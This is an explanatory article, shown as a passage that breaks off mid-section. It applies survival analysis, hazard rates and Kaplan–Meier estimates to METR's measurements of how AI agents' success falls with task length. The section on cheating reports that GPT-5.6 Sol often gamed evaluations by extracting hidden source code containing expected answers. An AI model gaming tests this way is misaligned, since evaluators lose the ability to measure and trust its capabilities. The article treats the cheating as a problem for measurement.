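# Survival analysis and hazard rates in estimates of AI agent task horizons and existential catastrophe

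## Survival curves, hazard rates and the Kaplan–Meier estimate

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long something lasts before a particular event ends it, such as a patient's death, a return to smoking, the failure of a fuel pump or a divorce. The methods go back to nineteenth-century insurers, who needed profitable rates for ships and lives, according to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute NIST. They are now routine in medicine and engineering. More recently, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, asked in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) whether AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks through a series of actions) fail at a constant rate as their tasks get longer. Ord and others have also estimated the risk of existential catastrophe (human extinction, or another permanent destruction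 of humanity's long-term potential) per year or per century.

### Rates, probabilities and total risk

The survival function, S(t), is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The hazard rate, h(t), is the rate at which the event happens at time t among items that have lasted until t. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading of 45 miles per hour, which gives the speed at one instant and may change at the next.

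Either function determines the other. Over a very short interval dt, a fraction h(t)dt of the survivors fail, so S(t) drops by S(t)h(t)dt. Dividing by S(t) shows that the logarithm of S falls at the rate h(t). Adding up these falls from time 0, where S = 1, gives

S(t) = exp(−H(t)),

where H(t), the cumulative hazard, is the area under the hazard curve between 0 and t. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial for cancer researchers, suggest thinking of H(t) as the number of events each individual would expect by time t if the event could repeat. It can therefore exceed 1. Among their 825 women with ovarian cancer the estimated five-year survival was 29%, which makes H about 1.24.

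A hazard rate is easy to confuse with a probability, and the two are nearly equal when the rate is low. If the hazard is constant at 0.01 per year, the chance of the event within a year is 1 − e^(−0.01), or 0.995%. At 0.5 per year the chance is 39%, and at 2 per year it is 86%. A rate, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. A rate of 2 per year means that a machine would use two parts a year on average if someone replaced each part as it failed.

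Multiplying the yearly hazard by the number of years overstates the total risk over a long period, because whatever has already failed cannot fail again. A hazard of 0.01 per year for a century gives H = 1 and a total risk of about 63%, not 100%. Conversely, a total risk of 20% over a century means H = −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.223, or an average hazard of 0.0022 per year. This average is the same whether the danger is spread evenly over the hundred years or falls entirely in the first ten.

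### Exponential, Weibull and log-logistic curves

The simplest assumption is that the hazard is constant. If h(t) = λ, then H(t) = λt and S(t) = e^(−λt), the exponential curve. Its half-life, the time it takes for the chance of survival to halve, is ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ.

An exponential lifetime is memoryless. An item that has already lasted a time u has a chance S(u + t)/S(u) of lasting a further t, and for an exponential curve this simplifies to e^(−λt), the same chance a new item has. Radioactive atoms behave this way, but people and most machines do not, so statisticians also use more flexible curves.

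The Weibull curve is S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where the scale s is the time by which survival has dropped to 37%. The hazard falls over time if the shape κ is below 1, stays constant if κ is 1, which makes the curve exponential, and rises if κ is above 1. NIST gives the example of fuel pumps with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 8,000 hours of use. After five years at 800 hours a year, the cumulative hazard is H = (4,000/8,000)^1.5 ≈ 0.354, so about 30% of the pumps have failed. Clark and colleagues give leukaemia patients as an example of a rising Weibull hazard and patients recovering from surgery as an example of a falling one.

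The log-logistic curve is S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the time at which survival is one half, not the hazard h(t). The odds of survival, S/(1 − S), equal (h/t)^β, so each doubling of t divides them by 2^β. The hazard falls throughout if β is at or below 1, but rises at first and falls later if β is above 1.

These curves can agree closely in the middle of their range and diverge at the ends. Suppose an exponential curve, a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 and a log-logistic curve with β = 1 all give 50% survival at one hour. At fifteen minutes they give 84%, 74% and 80% respectively. At sixteen hours the surviving fraction is 1 in 65,536 for the exponential curve, about 1 in 39 for the Weibull curve and 1 in 17 for the log-logistic curve. Data gathered near one hour would do little to distinguish the curves, so a forecast for sixteen hours would depend almost entirely on the analyst's choice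 of formula.

### Censoring and the Kaplan–Meier estimate

Real data rarely include every subject's full lifetime. A study may close while some patients are still alive, or an engineer may end a test before every part has failed. For the patients or parts that remain, we know only a minimum duration. This is called censoring, or more exactly right censoring, because the missing time lies to the right of the last observation on a timeline.

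*Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (Kaplan and Meier, 1958) popularised a way to estimate the survival curve from censored data without assuming a formula for it. For each failure time, the method calculates the fraction of items under observation just before that time that survive past it. The estimate of S(t) is the product of these fractions for all failure times up to t. Censored items count in the denominators only until they leave observation.

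Suppose a program is run six times. Three runs fail, at hours 1, 3 and 6. An operator stops the other three while they are still working, at hours 2, 4 and 8.

| Hour | What happens | Runs going just before | Share that get past | Estimate of S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | failure | 6 | 5/6 | 0.833 |
| 2 | operator stops a run | 5 | | 0.833 |
| 3 | failure | 4 | 3/4 | 0.625 |
| 4 | operator stops a run | 3 | | 0.625 |
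| 6 | failure | 2 | 1/2 | 0.3125 |
| 8 | operator stops a run | 1 | | 0.3125 |

Two shortcuts give very different estimates of survival past hour 6. Dropping the stopped runs leaves three runs, all of which failed, so the estimate is 0, even though one of the dropped runs was still working at hour 8. Counting the stopped runs as survivors gives 3/6, or 0.5, which assumes that the runs stopped at hours 2 and 4 would have lasted past hour 6. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, 0.3125, counts each run only for the time it was observed. Because the last run was still working at hour 8, the method gives only a range for S(t) beyond that point, from 0 to 0.3125.

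Kaplan and Meier make the same point with larger numbers. Of 100 items tested, 30 last one year and 15 last two. A second batch of 1,000 has been tested for only one year, with 250 survivors. Pooling the batches gives a one-year survival estimate of 280/1,100, or 0.255. Half of the first batch's one-year survivors also survive the second year, so the two-year estimate is half of that, or 0.127. Leaving out the 250 survivors that have not yet been tested for a second year would give 15/850, or 0.018.

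The method assumes that censoring carries no information about what would have happened next, which usually cannot be checked from the data. Clark and colleagues give the example of patients who leave a trial because their condition is getting worse. Similarly, if the operator in the example above tends to stop runs that look stuck, the remaining runs are less likely to fail than the stopped ones, and the survival estimate comes out too high. Precision depends mainly on the number of failures rather than the sample size, so according to NIST, a test in which 5 out of 10 items fail is more informative than one in which 2 out of 1,000 fail.

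### AI agents in a waiting game

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied these tools to AI agents. They adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered young children one treat now or a larger reward for waiting. At each of up to 20 steps, an agent had to say whether it would wait or eat the marshmallow. Eating, which they call a claim, ended the run with a reward of 1, while waiting through all 20 steps earned 2. The event is the first claim, and a run without one is censored at step 20. Because only a claim can end a run early, the Kaplan–Meier curve is just the share of agents still waiting.

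The team collected 84,540 runs from eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, all well behind the current frontier. They tested each model under 64 conditions, covering every combination of four factors: whether the agent could see what its peers did, whether using a self-questioning tool was required or optional, the agent's assigned age (child, adult, senior or none), and its assigned attitude to marshmallows (craving, liking, neutral or none).

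About 6.2% of agents claimed at the first step and 17.6% at some point, so the pooled curve drops at once and then declines slowly to about 0.82. (The paper counts 14,025 claims, which is 16.6% of valid runs; the 17.6% may be an average over experimental cells.) The area under the curve, which measures agents' average wait within the limit, was 16.47 steps. The paper also gives a median time to claim of about 17 steps, but that cannot be the median of the pooled curve, which stays above 0.8.

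Bogdanov and colleagues compared conditions by modelling the hazard at each step. Because the steps are discrete, the hazard is the probability that an agent claims at a step given that it has waited until then, and logistic regression can relate this probability to the conditions. The odds of claiming at a given step were 8.65 times as high for agents assigned the role of a child as for those assigned the role of an adult, and 5.60 times as high for seniors as for adults. The odds under a neutral attitude were about a quarter of those under craving. Seeing peers made no detectable difference to the odds, and compulsory self-questioning raised them by a factor of 1.10.

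The shape of the hazard also differed between models. It stayed low and nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and spiked in the first few steps for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, it peaked early and rose again from about step 14. A single success rate would have hidden these differences. It is less clear whether a claim amounts to a failure, because the rules allowed an agent to eat at any time, and one told to be a child who craves marshmallows may simply be playing the part. The authors caution that persona differences may reflect objectives the prompts induced, and they offer the task as a stress test, not a stand-in for deployment.

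### The mixture effect

The pooled hazard in that experiment is high at the first step and low afterwards. The pool contains very different agents, and the ones most inclined to claim leave it first, so the pooled hazard can fall even if no individual agent becomes steadier the longer it holds out.

Suppose a group of 2,000 items is half sturdy and half fragile. Sturdy items have a constant 0.9 probability of surviving each hour, and fragile items a constant 0.5. In the first hour, 100 sturdy and 500 fragile items fail, which is 600 out of 2,000, or 30%. That leaves 900 sturdy and 500 fragile items. In the second hour, 90 and 250 fail, which is 340 out of 1,400, or 24%. In the third, 81 and 125 fail, which is 206 out of 1,060, or 19%. The group's failure rate keeps falling towards 10%, the rate of the sturdy items, although no item's risk changes.

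This is the mixture effect, and statisticians call the underlying differences between members "frailty". In the classic account, *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (1985), Vaupel and Yashin write the group's hazard as the average hazard of the members who remain. In one of their examples, 80% of a group has a constant hazard of 0.06 and the rest 0.01. The group's hazard starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 by time 75. They apply the idea to released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls with time since release. Each prisoner may be growing less likely to reoffend, or the group may consist of some who have reformed and some who never will, each with a constant risk. A policy that relies on individuals improving with time would work only in the first case.

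This kind of selection appears in the marshmallow data. Bogdanov and colleagues tracked the share of peers who had already eaten, as seen by agents still waiting. For any one agent that share can only grow, yet the average sometimes fell, because agents surrounded by eaters were more likely to eat and drop out of the average. Removing the assigned personas also shrank the early spike in claims and flattened the hazard, so much of the spike came from particular conditions. Selection may also partly explain some of the ovarian cancer figures. The risk of death was highest in the first year after diagnosis, but survival also differed sharply by stage of disease, and women with the most advanced cancers would have died soonest.

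In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) extended the argument from two groups to a continuous range of hazards. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things with longer pasts to have longer futures. Suppose each thing has a constant hazard, and these hazards are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum K. Averaging the exponential survival curves gives S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt). The hazard of this averaged curve starts at K/2 and is close to 1/t once t is well beyond 1/K. Something that has lasted that long has roughly an even chance of lasting as long again. This result requires hazards arbitrarily close to zero. If every hazard is above some positive floor, the averaged hazard levels off at that floor, as it did at 10% above.

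The same formula applies to a single object with a constant but unknown hazard rate. Each year the object survives is evidence against the higher rates, so the estimated hazard falls even though the object has not changed. Ord distinguishes this evidential gain in robustness from a causal one, in which the object actually becomes tougher. The evidential gain can outweigh real decay. If the hazard grows as a power of time and its scale is uncertain in the same way, life expectancy can still increase with age. Exponential growth in the hazard, as in human old age, is too fast for the evidential gain to outweigh.

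A mixture of constant hazards never has a rising hazard, so if a group's hazard rises, the risk to at least some of its members must be rising. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, states which of the curves introduced earlier could come from items that each have a constant hazard. These include any Weibull curve with κ at or below 1 and any log-logistic curve with β at or below 1, but no log-logistic curve with β above 1. Within a standard model of human mortality, *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) derives the fall in death rates through childhood from the same kind of mixture, in which children carry different numbers of constant-rate risks.

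A falling hazard is therefore not enough to determine its cause. To find the cause, Ord suggests either inspecting each object closely enough to learn its own rate or running repeated experiments on the same object. Repeated runs are practical for an AI agent on a fixed task but impossible for human history.

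## How AI agents' success falls with task length

Ord's half-life analysis used data from METR, a research non-profit. METR gives AI agents software tasks of very different lengths, runs each agent several times on each task, and uses the success rates to estimate how long a task each agent can handle.

### METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. One of the shortest tasks, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster takes eight hours.

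These lengths measure how long a skilled person needs for each task. METR pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no valid timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and uses an expert's estimate instead. The measured length also depends on who attempts the task. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

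Task length is measured by how long a person takes, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a single thousand-hour task.

Each agent attempts each task about six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a log-logistic curve to the agent's results. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon, the h of the log-logistic formula. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), and the 99% horizon is h × (1/99)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues estimated 50% horizons of 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025). Over that period, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days.

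A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average over tasks on which the agent's success rate varies greatly. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, METR found that GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of the tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In survival terms, an agent that passes a two-hour task has lasted at least two hours, while an agent that fails it went wrong at some unknown point before the end. Every observation is therefore censored, meaning that the exact time of failure is unknown. The ordinary Kaplan–Meier estimate needs those times, so it does not apply. Analysts can instead assume a formula for the survival curve, as METR does, or fit a curve of any shape that never rises. Both methods combine many different tasks into one curve, as though a ten-minute task were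 the first ten minutes of a two-hour one.

### Ord's half-life model

Ord proposed a simple mechanism for the decline. Suppose a long task consists of many subtasks, failing any one of them fails the whole task, and the chance of failing is the same for each minute the task would take a human. An agent that succeeds at a one-hour task with probability p then succeeds at a two-hour task with probability p². The survival curve is exponential, and the 50% horizon is a half-life.

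This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work cannot simply repeat the process to do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both days' work.

In this model, the horizon for any success rate p is ln p/ln 0.5 times the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long. Ord combined these ratios with a seven-month doubling time to estimate how long after the 50% horizon the horizons for higher success rates would reach the same length.

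| Success rate | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Delay behind the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | about 1 year |
| 90% | about 1/7 | about 2 years |
| 99% | about 1/70 | about 4 years |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | about 6 years |

(At least one copy of the paper misprints the last ratio as 1/70.) Faster progress would shorten the delays. With a doubling time of four months, the 99% horizon would trail by about two years.

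Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, compared with 0.32 under a constant hazard. Ord judged the difference to be within the noise. But the other models' ratios were also lower than a constant hazard implies. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, rather than about 3 times shorter. On a Weibull curve, ratios of 4 to 6 correspond to a shape κ between about 0.8 and 0.6, which means a falling hazard.

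This was weak evidence, because METR does not measure the 80% horizon separately. METR (2026) explains that a two-parameter curve cannot fit the results on easy and hard tasks independently, so better results on hard tasks can lower the estimated 80% horizon.

The human data departed from the model more clearly. People in METR's sample succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. A constant hazard would give a success rate of 25% at 3 hours and about 0.4% at 12 hours, but the observed rate at 12 hours was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the human curve pools people of different ability, so the mixture effect could produce the same slow decline.

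Ord presented the constant hazard rate as a rough regularity and a default to test. He fitted the exponential curves to a published chart, compared them informally with METR's curves, and called for a proper statistical comparison. He also warned that the pattern might not hold outside this task suite, in which a program could score every task, agents did not have to interact with other agents, and resource limits were loose.

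### The evidence for a falling hazard

Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data in January. The shape parameter κ was below 1 for every model and for humans. It was roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but Hamilton found no link between a model's size and its κ. He warned that the estimates rest on limited data, particularly for early models that failed almost every task.

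Hamilton fitted this κ across many tasks, so it is a pooled shape. At twice the 50% horizon, success is 25% if κ is 1, 35% if κ is 0.6 and 41% if κ is 0.37. At half the 50% horizon the order reverses, and the same values of κ give 71%, 63% and 58%. A κ of 0.37 also reproduces the human figures, since a curve with 50% success at 1.5 hours then gives 22% at 12 hours.

This result led Ord to withdraw the constant-hazard hypothesis on 4 February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a Weibull curve has an extra parameter and so always fits at least as well as an exponential one. He was still puzzled by the κ of Claude Opus 4.5. The model had an excellent 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% one, so he had expected its κ to be close to the human value,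 but it was similar to that of other agents.

The title of Ord's post goes further than the data, which show that success across a pool of tasks falls more slowly with length than a constant hazard rate would predict. The data don't show whether the hazard falls during any single task.

In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted better than METR's log-logistic curve for seven models and worse for seven, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the log-logistic, so the comparison does not establish that the Weibull is the right replacement. In a research note for METR (2026), Barry then tested a wider range of curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting each curve to an agent's remaining results, and using it to predict the agent's success on the missing family. A log-logistic curve with one slope shared by all agents predicted best, with the Weibull curve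 and most of the other log-logistic versions close behind.

A shared slope works well, which is consistent with Hamilton's finding that κ does not improve with capability. Both results suggest that progress has mostly stretched the curve towards longer tasks without much changing its shape, although small differences in slope would be hard to detect in data this noisy.

Nguyen and Fithian found a problem that affects all of these smooth curves. They let data from 26 AI models determine how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time humans need for it. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their curves predicted unseen results better than the shared-slope log-logistic on all twelve measures, with the largest gains for models whose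 horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes.

If success hardly falls between 2 and 30 minutes and then starts falling again, the pooled hazard must drop close to zero and rise afterwards. A Weibull hazard cannot fall and then rise, so a single κ averages over these changes. Some of them may come from which tasks METR happened to include at each length.

### Horizons at high reliability

The choice of curve matters most when an agent has to succeed nearly every time. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the table compares an exponential curve, a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6, and a log-logistic curve with the same 80% horizon as the Weibull.

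| | Exponential | Weibull | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 69 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Success on a 2.5-hour task | 84% | 74% | 73% |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% | 38% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 27% |

The Weibull and log-logistic columns are almost the same at 2.5 hours and close at 20 hours. To tell the two models apart, METR would need precise success rates on tasks lasting seconds or a working week, and its data are poor for both.

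On very short tasks, where failures are rare, the two curves predict different failure rates. Hamilton estimates that detecting such differences could take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon for similar reasons. It would need many more very short tasks, reliable human timings for them, and confidence that none of the tasks was broken. The 228-task suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the 40-hour row of the table is an extrapolation.

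Failures on easy tasks also distort the estimates for other task lengths. METR notes that if a curve predicts 99.9% success on some tasks and the agent manages only 90%, the fitted curve becomes much shallower. Barry demonstrated this by altering Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours.

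In Ord's comparison of the fitted curves, the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. The table's curves differ by a factor of just over two at 99% because they are constructed to agree at 80%. With the same 50% horizon and a κ of 0.6, curves that differ 20-fold at 99% would also differ about twofold at 80%. Ord considers the Weibull slightly more plausible before seeing the data, but he regards the 99% horizon as deeply uncertain.

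METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow much the same trend as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar rates. This similarity is less informative than it looks, because if every agent's curve has roughly the same slope, the formula makes each horizon a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so they all grow together whether or not agents are becoming more reliable on easy work.

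### Current estimates

By early 2026, the best agents' time horizons were approaching the length of the longest tasks in the suite. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A few tasks can change such an estimate substantially. When Barry excluded the tasks that METR had made public, the estimate fell to about 7 hours, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours from this suite are unreliable.

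*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The earlier plot had shown horizons doubling about every four months, down from seven in the original study.

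Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. One such task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Agents' survival curves may therefore differ considerably between work that a program can check and work that it cannot.

### Cheating and failed human attempts

Estimates of task horizons also depend on what counts as a failure. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating runs as successes raised the estimate to over 270 hours.

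Discarding those runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. It also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. If an agent tends to cheat when it cannot find a legitimate solution, discarding those runs removes likely failures and makes the horizon too long, much as when an operator stops runs that look stuck. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

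The human times have a similar problem, because METR averages only successful attempts and people often fail. In the original study, 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 4 hours and a third gives up after 6. The third person's time is censored, but it still shows that they had not finished by 6 hours. The geometric mean of the two successes is 2.8 hours, while the Kaplan–Meier median, which includes the third person, is 4 hours. A wrong answer submitted after an hour is harder to interpret, because the person may have needed a few more minutes or may never have succeeded.

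ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Correcting for errors in the human times can lower them. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore likely to include many overestimates, which inflate the horizons of the strongest models. Barry added more noise to the task lengths and used the resulting changes in the horizons to extrapolate back to no noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this suggested a reduction of 25% to 40% under METR's usual curve, though this estimate is very uncertain.

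Estimates of how fast horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves, because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. In ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. That analysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times would understate the length of hard tasks relative to easy ones, and correcting them could change the doubling time too.

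## Whether an agent's failure rate changes within a task

Because Hamilton's pooled shape κ was below 1, Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Inferring k, the shape of the hazard within a single task, from κ requires two further premises. The first is that a long task behaves like a short one continued, so that the first ten minutes of a two-hour task are as risky as a ten-minute task. The second is that tasks of the same length are about equally hard for the agent. If either is false, κ can be below 1 while the hazard within each task is constant or rising.

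### Are long tasks just short tasks continued?

Zhao calls the first premise the prefix assumption. It cannot be tested with METR's data, because each task in the suite has only one length. METR's choice of tasks gives some reason to doubt it. METR wants coherent pieces of work that don't split easily into independent parts, and its example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. The later hours of such a task depend on the earlier ones, which is not true of a series of short tasks.

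The premise that a long task is a short one continued also fits badly with Nguyen and Fithian's finding that difficulty hardly rises as the time a task takes humans increases from 2 to 30 minutes. If the premise were true, agents would almost stop failing after the second minute of human time and start failing again after the thirtieth.

### How much tasks of the same length differ

Ord had already raised the problem with the second premise in a footnote to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, where he pointed out that some tasks are probably easier than others per minute of human time. The mixture effect would then make the pooled hazard fall even if each task had its own constant hazard.

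GPT-5's chance of success varies widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. Over six runs per task, it passed roughly a third of these tasks every time, a third never and a third sometimes. If every task had a 50% chance of success, only about 1 in 32 would give the same result in all six runs. Across 26 AI models, Nguyen and Fithian found that all the runs in a set gave the same result in 83% of sets, whereas a standard fit that treats runs as independent predicts about 60%.

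Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each task's difficulty from the results of all the models that attempted it. Human time predicts this difficulty well, except for tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. A single difficulty score can't capture the fact that a task may suit one model and not another, so they also allowed a model's repeated runs on a task to be correlated. Jonas Moss (2026), whose analysis Zhao summarises, likewise allowed difficulty to vary among tasks of equal length. With this variation, the 80% horizon differed by about a factor of ten depending on whether it referred to a task of average difficulty for its length or to one drawn at random.

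The effect of length also depends on the kind of work. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks that take humans from under five minutes to over two hours. In software engineering, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. They conclude that reliability falls more than proportionally as tasks get longer and more complex. But they too compare different tasks at each length, so their result doesn't show how the hazard changes within a task.

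### Why the pooled curve cannot settle the question

Zhao worked out how little the pooled curve reveals. If β is at most 1, METR's log-logistic curve can be written as

1/(1 + (t/h)^β) = the average of e^(−λt) over tasks,

where each task has its own constant hazard λ. When β is exactly 1, the hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, which means that many tasks have a low hazard and a few have a very high one.

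The same curve is equally compatible with hazards that rise within tasks. In an extreme case, each task has a breaking point where the agent always fails, and it never fails earlier, so the hazard within each task rises as sharply as possible. If the breaking points are spread widely enough, the share of tasks the agent survives can still follow any declining curve, including a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6.

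Zhao assumes that every task has the same within-task shape k and that tasks differ only in their overall level of hazard. A pooled Weibull curve with shape κ can then come from any k at or above κ, and a log-logistic curve with shape β from any k at or above β. A κ of 0.6 therefore rules out only values of k below 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards that varied between tasks, the fitted κ was 0.53, lower than Hamilton's estimates for the leading models.

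If an agent gets through the first hour of an unfamiliar task, an observer still has some reason to be more confident about the second, because the agent's success so far is evidence that its failure rate on that task is low, as Ord described for the Lindy effect. That confidence would not carry over to a different task.

### What repeated runs add

Suppose an agent passes half of its attempts at tasks of a certain length. If the tasks are all equally hard for the agent, two runs of the same task both succeed 25% of the time. If the agent always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest, both runs succeed 50% of the time. Agreement between runs therefore shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty, which the pooled curve alone does not.

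Running an agent twice on each task can test whether its hazard is constant. An agent with a constant hazard λ passes a task of length t with probability e^(−λt), so it passes both runs with probability e^(−2λt). This equals its chance of passing a single run of a task of length 2t with the same hazard. Since this holds for every λ, it also holds for the average over any mix of tasks, so the rate of passing both runs at length t should equal the single-run success rate at length 2t.

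If the hazard falls within tasks, doubling the length less than doubles the cumulative hazard, so the matching length is more than 2t. If the hazard rises, the matching length is less than 2t. With a Weibull hazard of shape k in every task, the matching length is 2^(1/k) × t. The table applies this formula to one of Zhao's examples, a pooled log-logistic curve with β = 0.8, and single-run success is the same in every row.

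| Hazard within each task | k | Two-run success at the 50% horizon | Matching length for a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 33% | 2.4t |
| Constant | 1 | 36% | 2t |
| Rising | 2 | 43% | 1.4t |
| Each task always or never solved | no upper limit | 50% | t |

Near its horizon, if GPT-5 passes half of its runs on the tasks with mixed results, its two-run success is 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/4), or about 42%. That is closer to the rising row than to the constant one, but the thirds are approximate and the first three rows are only ten percentage points apart.

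### Zhao's reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao applied the test to the run-level data METR released for its original and enlarged task suites. The two releases share 155 tasks, so they are not independent. No model's 95% interval lay entirely within the range that indicates a falling hazard. Zhao calls this a failure to detect a decline, not evidence that there is none.

For leading models, which Zhao defines as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, many intervals fell entirely within the range that indicates a rising hazard. One possible reason is that runs launched together can have the same outcome for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a shared infrastructure fault, which would look like a rising hazard. Zhao therefore repeated the test using only pairs of runs from different batches. Another check used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, excluding those whose times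 were estimated by experts.

| Runs compared | Older release: intervals showing a rise | Newer release: intervals showing a rise |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, all tasks | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 models |
| Pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, only tasks timed on people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The last row considerably weakens the case for a rising hazard. Using fewer tasks widens the intervals, but the estimates also moved closer to a constant hazard. Zhao's measure, 1/k, is 1 for a constant hazard and lower for a rising one. Its median over all the models in the newer release was 0.66 with every task, 0.78 with only the tasks that people were timed on, and 0.98 with only the tasks that had estimated times, though fewer models had enough data for the last figure. Because both subsets gave higher values than the full set, combining the two kinds of task may have produced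 part of the apparent rise.

The test also depends on assumptions that cannot be checked with METR's data. It assumes that repeated runs of a task are independent, that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length, that METR did not choose which tasks to rerun based on the results, and that the pooled curve is log-logistic. The direction of the result does not require a Weibull hazard within tasks. Zhao calculated that a leading model's apparent rise would be consistent with a constant hazard if the leftover correlation between runs were about 0.26 to 0.77, depending on the model and release. A direct check found no clear sign of such correlation but had little power to detect it. Random errors in the human times, by contrast, would tend to hide a rise.

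Even if all these assumptions hold, a k above 1 could instead mean that difficulty grows faster than human time. Suppose a one-hour task has a constant hazard of 0.5 per hour, and a comparable two-hour task has a constant hazard of 1 per hour. The cumulative hazard is 0.5 for the first task and 2 for the second, so it quadruples when the length doubles, as it would with k = 2, even though the hazard is constant within each task. To tell the two explanations apart, Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at several lengths.

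### Experiments that score every step

Researchers can avoid comparing different tasks by recording errors step by step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a long task in which every step is equally simple. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

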